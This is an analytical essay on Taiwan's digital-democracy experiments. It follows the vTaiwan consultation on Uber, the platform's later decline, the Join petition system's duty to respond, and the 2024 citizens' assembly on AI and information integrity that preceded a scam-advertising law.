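The Uber case is the closest vTaiwan came to regulating a large foreign technology company against its wishes. It began with a Pol.is survey in July 2015 and ended with Uber's drivers joining the taxi system after a rule change in 2019. In between, Taiwan's parliament raised the maximum fine for running an illegal taxi service from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million.

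Uber applied to invest in Taiwan in April 2013. It registered for data processing, electronic information and third-party payments, but not for transport, according to an inquiry report by the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates the others. Tang recalls that Uber at first worked legally, with rental cars and professional drivers, and then added uberX, in which people without professional licences drove their own cars. The transport ministry regarded uberX as an illegal taxi service and kept fining Uber.

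### A few hundred voters in two camps

The survey ran from 17 July to 15 August 2015. Its introduction, *UberX 自用車載客*, asked whether uberX should have to obey the same laws as taxis and rental companies, and told participants to begin each statement with "I feel". The survey contains 197 statements.

Accounts of the turnout vary widely. A text quoted in notes on the site Scrapbox reports more than 4,000 participants over four weeks. Uber's analysis of the votes, *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告*, counts more than 30,000 interactions, but the statements for which it gives a turnout had only 233 to 555 voters each. The figure of 200,000 on The Computational Democracy Project's case page covers everything vTaiwan has done, not just the Uber case.

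These figures can all be right. If the interactions were votes, 30,000 of them would average seven or eight for each of 4,000 people, and about 152 per statement. The number of voters on each statement matters most for judging agreement, and it was at most a few hundred. The highest agreement in Uber's analysis, 95 per cent of 233 voters, is about 221 people. The organisers had warned in the introduction that they were looking for areas of agreement, not counting people.

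Nishio's excerpt from a 2016 post by Tang gives the fullest account of how the groups changed. In the first few days, four groups merged into two. The critics, about 45 per cent of participants, united behind a demand, which had 75 per cent support, that Taipei's city government cancel Uber's company registration. Uber's supporters, 54 per cent, said they preferred Uber when they were not in a hurry, even if there were plenty of taxis. A week later, the critics' statement that the transport ministry should actively outlaw unlicensed passenger vehicles had 87 per cent support. The supporters' group had grown to 56 per cent.

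MIT Technology Review instead describes the anti-Uber group as about twice as large as the other. Tang's figures are more credible because Tang helped run the consultation and gave percentages for two dates.

Tang presents the critics' new statement as softer. It was milder in tone, but a crackdown on unlicensed vehicles would have ended uberX just as surely as cancelling the registration. The percentages also cannot show whether anyone changed their mind, because new people kept joining and different people may have voted on each statement.

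Participants remained divided on whether to let uberX carry on as it was. According to Uber's analysis, 81 per cent of those who had used Uber thought its existing protections were sufficient and that it should be allowed to operate, compared with 34 per cent of those who had not.

### What nearly everyone agreed on

MIT Technology Review counts seven statements with almost universal approval and quotes three, which called for fair regulation, registration of private passenger vehicles, and drivers' freedom to work with more than one fleet or platform. At the public meeting that followed, the moderator counted six and remarked that some contradicted each other. The moderator's summary adds better taxis, a way for Uber to pay tax that would convince the public, and stricter control than ordinary services receive. Passenger insurance, which had very high support in Uber's analysis, brings the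 total to seven. This list is a reconstruction, and the same points may have been divided differently among the original seven statements.

The Uber analysis mostly gives agreement among all voters, which could hide opposition in one group. But the two groups were close enough in size to allow a rough check. On insurance, 555 people voted and 92 per cent agreed. Suppose these voters split 44 to 56 between the groups, as participants did overall. Even if everyone who did not agree was in the smaller group, 82 per cent of that group (36 of its 44 percentage points) would still have agreed. The same calculation gives at least 68 per cent for fair regulation, which had 86 per cent support overall.

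Uber read the result as a mandate for a new ride-sharing law, with some justification. Of 487 voters, 82 per cent thought an arrangement like carpooling, but with the driver charging passengers, was workable. On the same assumption about the groups, at least 59 per cent of the critics' camp must have agreed. However, voters who found the idea workable did not necessarily want uberX legalised on Uber's terms.

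### What Uber promised in public

On the evening of 27 August 2015, Jaclyn Tsai brought together officials from three ministries, academics, Uber, the fleet operator Taiwan Taxi and the chairman of Taipei's taxi association. Nearly 200 people followed the livestream, and the full transcript is on archive.tw (2015). The transport ministry, Uber and Taiwan Taxi each had about fifteen minutes to respond to the survey.

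The ministry's representative argued that Uber set the fares, dispatched the cars and trained the drivers, and was therefore running a transport business. Taiwan's cities already had too many taxis, and their drivers earned little. Uber was welcome to enter the trade, but under existing licences. The representative also said the government was already discussing a higher grade of taxi.

Taiwan Taxi said it had offered its own app since 2011, and that selling marijuana through an app would not make marijuana legal. It also asked the government to give good taxis more freedom over fares, because Uber could charge several times the normal fare when demand was high while licensed drivers had to follow the meter. The association's chairman was tired of Uber but conceded that nobody could stop the technology, and offered to supply Uber with licensed cars.

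Uber asked for new rules that fitted part-time drivers using their own cars. Its lawyer agreed with the moderator's summary that the main difficulty was the vehicle, rather than professional licences or police checks, because a commercial vehicle had to be bought new.

The sharpest exchange was about insurance. In its slides, Uber promised NT$20 million of cover, and a participant asked which company provided it. Uber said that an international policy would top up the driver's own insurance if that ran out, and that nobody had yet made a claim, but it did not name the insurer. Its side later agreed to show the policy to Tsai's office, its only concrete commitment that evening. Uber also said it had begun paying tax in Taiwan but gave no figure for its income there. Tsai closed the meeting by asking for that figure, and for a clear answer on whether Uber's Taiwanese company would be liable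 in a dispute or passengers would have to claim abroad.

Nobody agreed to a draft rule. The moderator called the discussion "stage zero" and expected at least another thirty days of online debate. The text quoted on Scrapbox reports that Uber agreed to the survey result and that the government pledged to turn every consensus item into regulation, but the transcript contains neither commitment. Both may have come later. Tang summed up the consensus as paying tax, displaying registration and providing proof of insurance, but conceded that uberX "did not yet meet these promises".

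### A new kind of taxi and a much larger fine

The transport ministry's 2016 reform created the "diversified taxi". According to *PTS's MOTC approves new diversified TAXI service system*, a report by Taiwan's public broadcaster, these taxis could not be yellow, and passengers had to book them through an app or board them at designated places. Otherwise, companies could largely design their own service. The report's Chinese headline presented the scheme as a way to resist Uber. Tang later said that the scheme came out of the 2015 consultation and allowed surge pricing (higher fares at busy times). Fares could not fall below the metered rate.

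The reform gave Uber a legal way to operate but did not make the company give up private cars. In an undated post, Uber said that asking it to register as a taxi company was "absurd", and compared regulating it like a taxi to eating soup with chopsticks.

In November 2016 the ruling party's caucus in parliament proposed the NT$25 million maximum fine. The highway authority asked Apple and Google to remove Uber's apps from their stores. In an open letter to President Tsai Ing-wen on 17 November, Uber objected that no court had ruled on the matter and that the penalty had no precedent anywhere in the world. Fortune (2016) reported that the company wanted the president to let Taiwan's people decide whether they wanted its services.

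Parliament passed the change to Article 77 of the Highway Act on 16 December, and Uber's own post about the vote confirms the date. On 27 December the cabinet said it welcomed innovative companies but expected them to obey the law and compete fairly.

Uber began to make concessions once the new fines applied. *Taipei Times' Uber Taiwan to launch service using taxis* describes a partnership with a taxi drivers' union that began in the month the amendments took effect. Uber still did not intend to drop uberX. According to *PTS's Uber extends olive branch to motc, taxis*, Uber soon faced up to NT$45.1 million in fines and had written to the ministry about working with taxi companies. It ended its private-car service in February 2017.

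### The rental-car route and its closure

Uber returned on 13 April 2017, using cars and drivers from rental companies. A rental company could legally supply a car with a driver, but most passengers used the service as they would a taxi. By 2019, according to Uber, about 10,000 drivers and 200 to 300 rental companies depended on it.

The ministry then proposed Article 103-1, a change to the transport regulations that would separate rental cars from taxis by setting a one-hour minimum for car rentals. In *SayIt's 2019-04-10 Meeting with Amit Jain* (2019), recorded while the ministry was still consulting on the draft, Uber's Amit Jain told Tang that 95 per cent of trips took less than an hour, so nearly the whole business would have to change.

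Tang wanted the drivers to become diversified-taxi drivers. They would need to pass another exam and put new plates on their cars, but could keep the cars. Uber had two main objections. Its business relied on lower fares at quiet times as well as higher fares at busy times, and the rules allowed only the higher fares. There was also a cap on the number of taxis, and Tang accepted that adding these drivers would bring the total close to it. Uber added that its taxi partners faced pressure from the rest of the industry whenever they asked for a trial of flexible pricing. Tang suggested that Uber become a fleet operator itself, so that it would not have to rely on partners to resist that pressure.

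The draft had drawn more than 7,000 comments on Join, the government's participation platform. Jain said many commenters were worried about the rental companies. Tang replied that the ministry had read the comments and would clarify the wording and help drivers convert. These concessions concerned how to carry out the policy and left the separation of rental cars from taxis in place. An opinion article in Taipei Times (2019) argued that the measure put business before consumers and would drive some drivers underground. The article called it the "Uber clause", a name PTS had used for the earlier fines.

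Uber's drivers did move into the taxi system. Tang later described Uber as a fully registered taxi fleet that never charged less than the metered fare, and said in another interview that all the cars it dispatched were now also taxis.

### Which points became rules

The table compares the seven points of agreement with the transport rules that followed. The percentages come from Uber's analysis.

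| Point of agreement | Support | What the rules did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair regulation that does not protect vested interests | 86% of 429 | Put Uber's drivers and taxi drivers in one system, but kept the price floor and the cap on numbers | Altered |
| Registration of private passenger vehicles | Not stated | Required taxi plates and raised the fines for carrying passengers in private cars | Altered |
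| Freedom to join several fleets and platforms | Not stated | No matching rule on record | Unclear |
| Better taxis, with service as good as Uber's | 95% of 233 | Created app-booked taxis with surge pricing | Adopted |
| Passenger insurance for uberX cars | 92% of 555 | Made the drivers join the taxi system, where this insurance is compulsory | Adopted through taxi status |
| A convincing way for Uber to pay tax | Not stated | Nothing in the transport rules; a separate vTaiwan case covered tax on online trade | Dropped from the transport rules |
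| Safety first, with checks on drivers | 94% of 471 | Required a professional licence and a taxi exam | Adopted through taxi status |

The adopted points are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. Taiwan already required professional licences and insurance for taxis before the survey. The ministry therefore met two of the three points by applying its existing system to Uber's drivers, which it had said at the meeting it wanted to do. The taxi reform is the new rule most likely to have come from the consultation, although the ministry was discussing higher-grade taxis by August 2015.

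Registration changed the most as it became law. A participant could easily have supported it believing that registered private cars would be allowed to carry passengers. The government instead made it much riskier to carry passengers in private cars and required anyone who wanted to keep doing so to join the taxi system.

Some later accounts also credit the public with rules that came from elsewhere. The Scrapbox page quotes a description of the consensus that includes a ban on uberX charging less than the minimum fare and a ban on app-based cars picking up passengers on the street. Neither point appears in Uber's analysis, the three statements that MIT Technology Review quotes or the moderator's summary, but both are features of the diversified taxi. Whoever wrote the description seems to have mistaken parts of the eventual regulation for survey results, or to have mixed up two consultations.

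### How one case became both a success and a failure

In the Open Culture Foundation's 2017 review, 李 and 曾 listed Uber and online alcohol sales as cases where a draft went forward but stalled in the legislative process because the public controversy was too great. Tang, however, counted uberX among vTaiwan's laws, and MIT Technology Review reported new regulations "along the lines vTaiwan had produced". Both accounts are defensible because they describe different measures.

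The organisers could point to the taxi reform, a real regulation that addressed the most popular statement in the survey. But there was no special law for ride-sharing in private cars, which Uber had asked for in 2015 and was still asking for on the day parliament raised the fines. 李 and 曾 do not say which draft stalled, but such a law would fit their description.

How the case looks also depends on when it is judged. The review covers 2014 to 2016, when Uber was still running uberX in defiance of the ministry, and appeared in the year Uber left and came back with rental cars. Anyone judging the case then would have seen a company avoiding the taxi rules, but after 2019 they would have seen registered taxis with insurance and licensed drivers. For supporters of uberX, though, the case looks worse after 2019, because the rental-car route had closed as well.

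### Whether agreement or pressure settled the outcome

On a favourable reading, the public agreed that drivers needed insurance, licences and fair competition, and the government based its rules on that consensus and made a reluctant company comply. On a more sceptical reading, the fines and pressure from the taxi industry decided the outcome, and the government would have adopted much the same rules without a survey.

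The date when Uber complied does not show whether the favourable or the sceptical reading is right, because under both a company would hold out until the state forced it to comply. The readings differ only on where the rules came from. Uber continued uberX for about seventeen months after the public meeting and ended it within eleven weeks of parliament's vote on the fines, which is strong evidence that the fines worked and that public agreement alone did not.

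The two readings imply different outcomes where the public disagreed with the ministry or the taxi industry. If the content of the rules came from the consensus, some popular proposals should have become law over those objections. If it came from pressure, those proposals should have failed, and the rules should contain protections for taxis that the public had not requested.

Most of the evidence favours the sceptical reading. Letting drivers charge for shared rides had the support of 82 per cent of voters, and probably a majority in both camps, but the government made no legal provision for it. The ban on fares below the meter protects taxi drivers, and no documented consensus statement included it. Tang told Uber in 2019 that taxi drivers did not mind surge pricing at all but did object to being undercut, and the rules match that position exactly. Even the permission for surge pricing,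 which Tang credits to the consultation, resembles the freedom that Taiwan Taxi had asked for at the meeting.

The order of events after 2016 supports the same conclusion. The ruling party's caucus proposed the higher fines more than a year after the survey, under a different government from the one that had commissioned it. Article 103-1 came nearly four years after the survey and dealt with rental cars, whereas the survey had been about private ones. According to Tang, vTaiwan was intended to discuss only tax, insurance and registration for uberX drivers. The decision about which vehicles could compete with taxis was therefore largely outside its scope.

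Still, the taxi industry did not get everything it might have wanted. Existing drivers had to accept thousands of Uber drivers as licensed competitors, in cars that no longer had to be yellow. The ministry also planned to let diversified taxis operate without a meter and quote fares through an app, one of the changes Uber had sought in 2019. *PTS's New Reform* reports that some taxi drivers opposed this because they feared a price war. An industry in full control of the rules would probably have blocked the plan, which fits the survey's most popular demand, that the government use Uber's arrival to improve taxis. The consultation may well have helped ministers justify modernising the taxi trade, even though it took the fines to get Uber to join that trade.

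## Why government stopped using vTaiwan, and what a duty to respond achieved instead

By the time Uber's drivers joined the taxi system in 2019, ministries had almost stopped bringing new issues to vTaiwan. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who had helped to set it up, later said that it "hasn't been used for any major decisions since 2018". He added that the government did not have to adopt the recommendations, so "legislators don't take it seriously". In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Beth Noveck, whose GovLab had held up vTaiwan as a model for other countries, quotes both remarks from the Daily Beast, an American news site. She reaches much the same verdict, concluding that vTaiwan's early success did not give the public a lasting place in policymaking.

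Noveck had been more hopeful in 2018, telling MIT Technology Review that vTaiwan was "far more institutionalized" than similar projects elsewhere, although it shared their main weakness, that governments were free to ignore the results.

### How far vTaiwan declined

Tang's own figures support Hsu's date, though one might discount Hsu's criticism a little because Hsu had belonged to the opposition and was already calling vTaiwan toothless in 2018. vTaiwan's website gave a total of 26 cases in August 2018. In January 2020, Tang told the GovLab that the number had not changed, though a few of the older cases had gone from draft to law. The transcript of that conversation (Gambrell, Tang and Noveck 2020) mentions one case in progress, on electric scooters. Taipei, which has bicycle lanes, wanted to class the vehicles as electric bikes, while places without such lanes preferred to class them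 as scooters, so the question needed a national answer. The people affected had reached an agreement, but no regulation had followed.

Government use of vTaiwan did decline, but from a lower point than the critics assumed, because the consultation process had contributed to only a handful of laws. Noveck credits it with 26 pieces of national legislation, but 26 was the number of cases, not laws. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of a book that Tang co-wrote, also overstates the record. It reports "legislative action" in 80 per cent of 28 cases, where the organisers had written "decisive government action".

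vTaiwan did not close. A project for OpenAI in 2023 gave the volunteers new work, though from a company and not a ministry. By October 2025 they had no direct government support, and five to seven people kept the process going, according to Scrapbox's *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025), a note that quotes the participation network People Powered.

### Which explanations fit the dates

The Plurality chapter, which Tang co-wrote, attributes vTaiwan's decline to the pandemic, the effort it demanded of volunteers, its narrow subject matter and the lack of any rule requiring the government to respond. Other accounts stress vTaiwan's dependence on particular ministers, or the change of government in 2016. Most of these factors did some harm, but not all of them came at the right time to have started the decline.

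The pandemic came too late to have started vTaiwan's decline. It interrupted the weekly meetings from 2020, and Tang confirms that the group met less often, but the number of cases had already stopped growing. The change of government doesn't explain the decline either, because it came too early. vTaiwan lost the alcohol bill as a result, but several of its best-known cases, including the financial-technology sandbox, went ahead under the new president, whose party then stayed in power throughout the decline.

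Hsu's explanation, that vTaiwan lacked a legal mandate, is only half convincing. vTaiwan had no mandate in 2015 either, when ministries were using it regularly. The lack of one can't explain why they stopped, though it explains why they could stop without giving a reason. Tang had expected political pressure to make up for the missing mandate, because opposition parties gain from open government and would attack any cabinet that went back on its promise. That pressure had saved vTaiwan in 2016, but it failed after 2018, even though a co-founder of vTaiwan was an opposition legislator until 2020.

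vTaiwan's dependence on ministers explains more of the decline. Jaclyn Tsai's call for cases had given it a steady supply, and Tang recalls that the process at first looked like part of Tsai's portfolio of rules for new technology. Tang told the GovLab that the process would stay binding as long as some minister was willing to call in the others. But Tang became a minister in 2016, before the decline, and was still in the cabinet well after it, so having a sympathetic minister was evidently not enough. Tang attended about one vTaiwan meeting in ten, and much of Tang's effort went into the government's own platform, Join.

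Suitable topics probably became scarcer as well. Tang argued that vTaiwan worked best on issues that ministers and legislators knew almost nothing about, because they had no position to defend. Few issues are like that, and Tsai's programme had already collected many of those on which Taiwan's laws were out of date. The financial-technology case also led to sandboxes, which the government extended to self-driving vehicles, 5G and the platform economy, giving officials another way to deal with new technology. Wu Min Hsuan, an activist in the Sunflower Movement, told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that the government should have tried vTaiwan on larger questions such as pension reform, and that it "needs real power". A wider range of topics would have kept vTaiwan in use, but parties and ministries have a great deal to defend on pensions.

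The dates therefore best fit the explanation that ministries ran out of easy reasons to use vTaiwan just as they gained alternatives they controlled. An official could now call a meeting with trained colleagues instead of waiting for volunteers to gather opinions.

### Tang's reply: a laboratory whose methods moved into government

An interviewer put Hsu's criticism to Tang in an exchange that PDIS transcribed. Tang answered that vTaiwan was moving into a "lab-like, research-like role", while Join, the participation officers and state-run deliberative polls had become established parts of government. (In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public before and after its members study and discuss an issue.)

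Tang has described vTaiwan as a prototype, and a prototype hasn't failed just because people stop using it once the finished product exists. By January 2020 the participation officers had taken 60 cases through a process modelled on vTaiwan, at a rate of two a month. vTaiwan had handled 26 in about five years, or roughly one every ten weeks. Most of the facilitators in the new process were career officials, so it no longer depended on who attended on Wednesday evenings.

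The separation also benefited the volunteers, who could try things that no ministry would have commissioned. Before the 2020 election, they arranged for supporters of rival candidates to meet in person and helped to organise public fact-checking of the presidential candidates' statements. If one of their methods worked, Join could adopt it and the volunteers could move on to something else. The meetings continued even though none of the people who had sketched the original process in 2014 still attended regularly by then.

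The reply is persuasive about where the methods went, and it answers a good part of Noveck's complaint about institutions, but it leaves out a change in who controls the process. At vTaiwan, anyone could suggest a topic and volunteers ran the discussion. The participation officers instead vote among themselves to choose two cases a month, and their colleagues run the meetings. The sixty cases are also a count of discussions held, and as a measure of results that count has the same weakness as the 80 per cent figure.

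Tang set a harder test in the same conversation, saying that "without binding power there really is nothing left" of tools like these. By that standard, the successors improve on vTaiwan only if they bind the government more tightly, which Taiwan had tried to ensure by law.

### The clause that would have made the cabinet answer

The attempt was a single provision in a draft Digital Communications Act. Tang called the bill a product of vTaiwan and described the provision on at least three occasions, with varying strength. In the fullest version, recorded by Gambrell and colleagues, it would have authorised citizen-led forums on issues that cut across ministries and obliged the cabinet to respond to them. In a second account, Tang emphasised money and continuity, saying the state could give constant support to processes like vTaiwan without tying itself to that one. In a third, on archive.tw,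 Tang added that the act would define what counts as such a platform, and that the government should support one without having to control it.

A government could have a duty to support a forum without having a duty to answer it. Even the strongest version of such a duty would have reached only the second step of the ladder from no answer to an enforced rule, because the cabinet could have met it with a reasoned refusal. The gain would have been permanence, because only parliament can repeal a statute. Tang described the existing arrangements as being "at a level of regulation", which a cabinet can rewrite on its own.

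The rest of the bill covered internet companies' responsibilities. Shay & Partners' *NCC promotes regulatory reform of telecoms liberalisation* (2017) reports that the National Communications Commission, Taiwan's communications regulator, put the proposal out for comment in January 2017 after abandoning its earlier bills on digital convergence. The cabinet approved the new bill on 16 November. Radio Taiwan International's *Digital Communication Bill clears Cabinet* (2017) summarises the bill without mentioning public forums. It highlights a rule that would protect social media platforms from legal action if they removed copyrighted material as soon as they received notice.

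The bill reached parliament later that month. A year afterwards the cabinet was considering changes, and the Asia Internet Coalition (2018), whose members included Google, Facebook, Amazon and Twitter, wrote to the premier to object. The coalition had liked the original text because it followed the Manila Principles, standards that limit platforms' liability for what their users post. Parliament did not pass the bill before its term ended in early 2020.

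Tang gave "a very technical reason" for the failure. The provision placed the duty on the cabinet as a whole, but President Tsai Ing-wen had since promised a ministry or council for digital affairs in a second term, so the wording was out of date. The opposition's candidate had made the same promise, and Tang expected the law setting up the new body to include the duty, with support from all four parties in parliament.

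The explanation accounts for the provision better than for the bill. If all four parties had wanted the duty, they could have changed a few words to name the new authority once it existed. The dispute over platforms more likely delayed the bill as a whole, and it also fits what happened next. Taipei Times (2021) reported in May 2021 that the regulator hoped to send a new version to the cabinet that autumn. By December its commissioners had approved a framework of eleven chapters, four of which, according to World Law Group's *Taiwan* (2022), set out obligations for online intermediaries, hosting services and platforms. In August 2022, politicians and media experts demanded that the regulator drop a draft digital intermediary services act, which they saw as a threat to free speech online. The regulator told Taipei Times that it had not finalised the draft or sent it to the cabinet.

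The new Ministry of Digital Affairs opened that same month with Tang at its head, which removed the obstacle Tang had described. But the duty to respond, which would have secured vTaiwan's position, still did not become law. In November 2024 the volunteers held a meeting on whether the central government should make online deliberation a regular part of policymaking, a question that would have made little sense if the law had already settled it. The most likely reason the duty failed is that it was a small part of a bill that powerful companies and their critics were fighting over for other reasons.

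### How Join makes an agency reply

Join, a platform the government opened in February 2015, lets anyone eligible propose a policy. If 5,000 people sign a proposal, the responsible agency must publish a reply within two months, saying whether it accepts the proposal and why. This duty comes from administrative directions, which rank below a statute.

| Arrangement | What sets off the reply | What the duty rests on | Can an agency avoid the topic? |
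|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan | An agency accepts a topic | A minister's promise | Yes, by refusing it |
| The draft act, as Tang described it | A citizen-led forum takes up an issue that cuts across ministries | A statute that parliament did not pass | No |
| Join | 5,000 people sign a petition | Administrative directions | Not after the 5,000th signature |

The trigger is the main improvement on vTaiwan. A ministry cannot keep a popular petition off Join, however much it dislikes the subject. Five thousand signatures amount to about 0.02 per cent of Taiwan's 23 million people, so a fairly small campaign can succeed. Subjects range well beyond technology and include the hour at which the high-school day starts. Tang has often pointed to people under 18, who cannot vote and for whom Join was the main way to put an issue on the agenda, sometimes together with people in their seventies. (The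 low threshold also helps organised interests. Uber could have met it with its drivers alone, without persuading a single passenger.)

Besides petitioning, people can use Join to comment on draft regulations, as thousands did on the rental-car rule aimed at Uber, and to follow how agencies spend their budgets. The discussion pages borrow from Better Reykjavik, an Icelandic platform, and show arguments for and against a proposal in separate columns. Tang's team changed the ranking so that the most disliked arguments rise to the top along with the most liked, on the theory that the point that most annoys the other side is often the strongest.

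Far more people have used Join than vTaiwan. Tang told the GovLab that Join had had more than 10 million visitors by January 2020, and the Plurality chapter gives a daily average of 11,000, though a visit can be very brief. The National Development Council's *109 年公共政策網路參與平臺公民參與情形調查報告* (2020), a survey of registered members, found that 82 per cent had visited the site ten times or fewer and 20 per cent only once. Members were more likely than Taiwan's internet users in general to be aged 20 to 49, to have a degree and to live in one of the big municipalities. The under-18s and the seventy-year-olds show what the site allows, but about 83 per cent of members were in the age group between them. Join's participants, like vTaiwan's, are whoever signs up, whereas the digital ministry chose participants at random for its 2024 assembly on scam advertising.

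### Agencies mostly adopt what they already favour

Petitioners want to know whether an official reply changes anything, which a count of replies doesn't show. Tsao's *A Study on Content Analysis of E-Participation*, a thesis completed at Taiwan's National Central University in early 2019, examined the petitions that had gathered enough support to receive an official answer. It sorted them by type of policy, the kind of politics involved and what the petitioners were asking for, then compared these features with how far the agencies had adopted the proposals.

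None of the three made a difference. Agencies adopted more of a proposal when it agreed with existing law and with the position they already held. Tsao concludes that citizens had gained the power to set the agenda, but that the government used petitions mainly to see which way public opinion leaned, which fell well short of its announced goal of shared decision-making.

Given this finding, an adoption rate for Join can overstate the public's influence. Suppose 100 petitions pass the threshold and 40 of them match what the agency already thinks. If the agency adopts 36 of those 40 and 4 of the other 60, its adoption rate is 40 per cent. But at most the 4 petitions that went against the agency's position could show that the public changed the agency's mind. The agency might have done what the other 36 asked without any petition. vTaiwan's 80 per cent figure has the same problem, since ministries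 supplied most of the cases.

Tsao's result has a more charitable reading. An agency cannot grant within two months something that only parliament can enact, so some refusals reflect the limits of its powers rather than its preferences. A petition that supports an agency's position may also help it persuade the finance ministry or a reluctant minister. And an agency may change its position years after a refusal, too late to be counted in a study of its replies. These are all possible, but each requires someone inside government who wants the change.

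Taiwan's open-government plan for 2021 to 2024 is another example of how officials choose among proposals. Booth and Hung (2022), in *Initial Independent Review of the Taiwan Open Government National Action Plan 2021–2024*, report that the government began with 32 possible commitments and opened 12 of them to public consultation, on Join and in meetings. It received 46 submissions online. A task force of officials and outsiders, together with 13 ministers, selected six. The final plan had 19 commitments, six of which civic groups had proposed, so outsiders did influence it. Yet the reviewers saw substantial potential in only nine of the 19, and judged that most of the others would continue existing work or bring modest change. Their reservations carry more weight because they were writing for the National Development Council, which had a large part in the plan.

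Decide Madrid, the city's site for citizens' proposals, shows how few ideas from an open platform may become policy. It attracted almost half a million registrations. Noveck reports that residents had submitted 28,000 proposals since 2015 and that one became policy, after which registrations fell steeply. This figure isn't directly comparable with Join's record, because the 28,000 includes every idea anybody typed in, many of which must have been impractical or repetitive, while Tsao looked only at petitions that already had thousands of supporters. Still, half a million people who see one result are likely to give up on the site. Noveck told Tang that such platforms collect ideas without helping people turn them into something an official could carry out. vTaiwan made a serious attempt to provide that help, which a petition site with a signature threshold largely doesn't offer.

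### What a duty to respond buys

The duty to respond gives people a hearing even without a sympathetic minister. Once a petition on Join has enough signatures, the agency responsible has to assign someone to the subject, even if it would rather ignore it. Join stayed active through the pandemic and after ministries had lost interest in vTaiwan, though the duty may not be the only reason. Join also has public funding, civil servants to maintain it and a simpler task for its users, any of which might have kept it running.

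A written reply is useful even when it is a refusal, because it commits the agency to a reason that others can check. If a ministry rejects a proposal as too expensive, petitioners can ask for the estimate, and a member of parliament can raise it with the minister. How useful the reply is depends on the quality of its reasons. Booth and Hung found that people who ask Taiwanese agencies for official documents can receive a stock refusal, such as "for internal use only", and that civic groups wanted a rule requiring more helpful explanations. An agency could answer a petition in the same way and still meet its deadline.

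Specific reasons do not guarantee a different decision either. The volunteers' record of their November 2024 meeting, vTaiwan (2024), describes public deliberations over whether to close small rural schools. Participants recommended keeping the schools open, but local governments often closed them anyway, citing a lack of money. That reason was formally adequate, and the participants could do nothing more about the decision.

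The same meeting considered whether the law should go further. A Pol.is survey beforehand drew 56 participants and 1,080 votes. The software sorted 41 of them into a group of 35 who mostly wanted the government to make deliberation a formal part of policymaking and a group of six who feared that this would make it rigid. The participants were self-selected enthusiasts, so the survey is weak evidence of wider opinion in Taiwan, but they argued from experience. One proposal was to penalize agencies that fail to hold a deliberation. The group decided that this was possible in theory but would be even more contentious in practice, since the government had no incentive to accept it. Another was to require ministers to sit at the discussion tables and either make a commitment or respond to the result. Parliament might have imposed such rules, but participants thought that legislators saw themselves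 as the people's representatives and would not want to share the role. They were much more pessimistic than Tang, who forecast support from four parties.

Participants also thought that a stronger procedure could do harm if it led to nothing. A compulsory deliberation that an agency ignores wastes the time of both officials and the public. Participants preferred to begin with a few model cases in departments that wanted them. This would repeat the selection of favourable cases that made vTaiwan's record look so good, but it might also be the only way to persuade the other departments.

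A duty to respond therefore makes it harder for government to ignore the public but does little to stop it from disagreeing. A regulator of frontier AI under the same duty would have to explain why it had rejected a public consensus, but could still reject it. Whether it changed course would depend on its leadership. Liu and Chiang (2024), in *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy*, a study for Taiwan's digital ministry, interviewed nine civic-technology communities in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea and found that their partnerships with government were vulnerable to shifts in political will. Booth and Hung advised departments to be ready to change their plans when outsiders make a good suggestion, and to reward the civil servants who do this work well, but a petition with 5,000 signatures can't compel them to do either.

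## Taiwan's 2024 assembly on scam advertising and the law that followed

On 23 March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry brought 447 people together online to discuss how large internet platforms should deal with false information in the age of AI. Less than four months later, parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which lets the ministry fine the largest advertising platforms for leaving scam advertisements online. The Act followed agreement among the citizens, but much of the rule on platforms was already under way when they met, and scam advertising was not their official subject.

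### What the invitation asked

Tang, the minister at the time, has since presented the assembly as Taiwan's response to deepfake scams, in which criminals use AI to fake a famous person's face or voice. In one account, Tang recalled that the ministry sent 200,000 text messages with the question "What should we do together about deepfake fraud?" But the message actually invited people to sign up for an online assembly on using AI to make information more reliable, and it mentioned neither fraud nor advertising. Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking service, has a copy, with a volunteer's note explaining why it was probably genuine.

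The Ministry of Digital Affairs' official report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, lists four topics. One was whether platforms should regulate themselves more or the government should supervise them more. The others were how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to reliable information, to help users, and to raise standards. The ministry's news release about the event, *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, said the results would inform AI policy and the testing of AI products. It did not mention an anti-fraud bill.

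Deepfake scams are a kind of false information, so the subjects overlap, and one outcome listed in the release was that platforms should stop false and fraudulent content from spreading. But Tang's later version greatly overstates how close the link to the law was.

### How the ministry chose participants and ran the discussion

The ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run the event with Stanford University. The 200,000 messages produced 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of about 0.9 per cent. The organisers drew a sample from these replies that matched the population by gender, age and place of residence. They also approached some people in the digital industry directly, so the selection was not entirely random. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, confirms the total of 447 participants.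 Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, adds that 436 stayed throughout and completed surveys before and after.

The official report contradicts Tang's statement that the participants also mirrored the population in education and occupation. About 88 per cent had a college degree or higher, including 35 per cent with a graduate degree, and 93 per cent used a computer or the internet at work, although the organisers had aimed for about half. People who answer a government text about AI are likely to be more educated and more interested in technology than those who ignore it, and weighting the results by age, gender and region does not correct for that. The sample was still probably more balanced than vTaiwan's open sign-up would have produced, and a company with a stake in the outcome could not have packed it with supporters.

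Participants met for one afternoon in 44 groups of about ten, and 12 of the groups were made up of people who worked in digital industries. They had two short videos and a briefing booklet on which seven experts had advised. Stanford's software did much of the moderating by managing speaking order and time, prompting quiet members to speak, discouraging offensive language and producing a live transcript. The official report describes no use of AI to summarise the discussions, and Tang has said that AI "only facilitates".

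Tang has also said that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go forward. But the figures for public support come from a survey in which each participant rated policy options that the organisers had written in advance, with arguments for and against. Each group's joint decision was which two questions to put to a panel of experts.

### What participants supported

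Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the organisers counted a rating of 6 or more as support. Most proposals had more than 80 per cent support. After the discussion, 85.3 per cent agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for reliable information, and 86.2 per cent agreed that the government should. At least 71 per cent must therefore have agreed with both, although the organisers had presented self-regulation and government supervision as alternatives. A minister could have cited the result in support of either approach.

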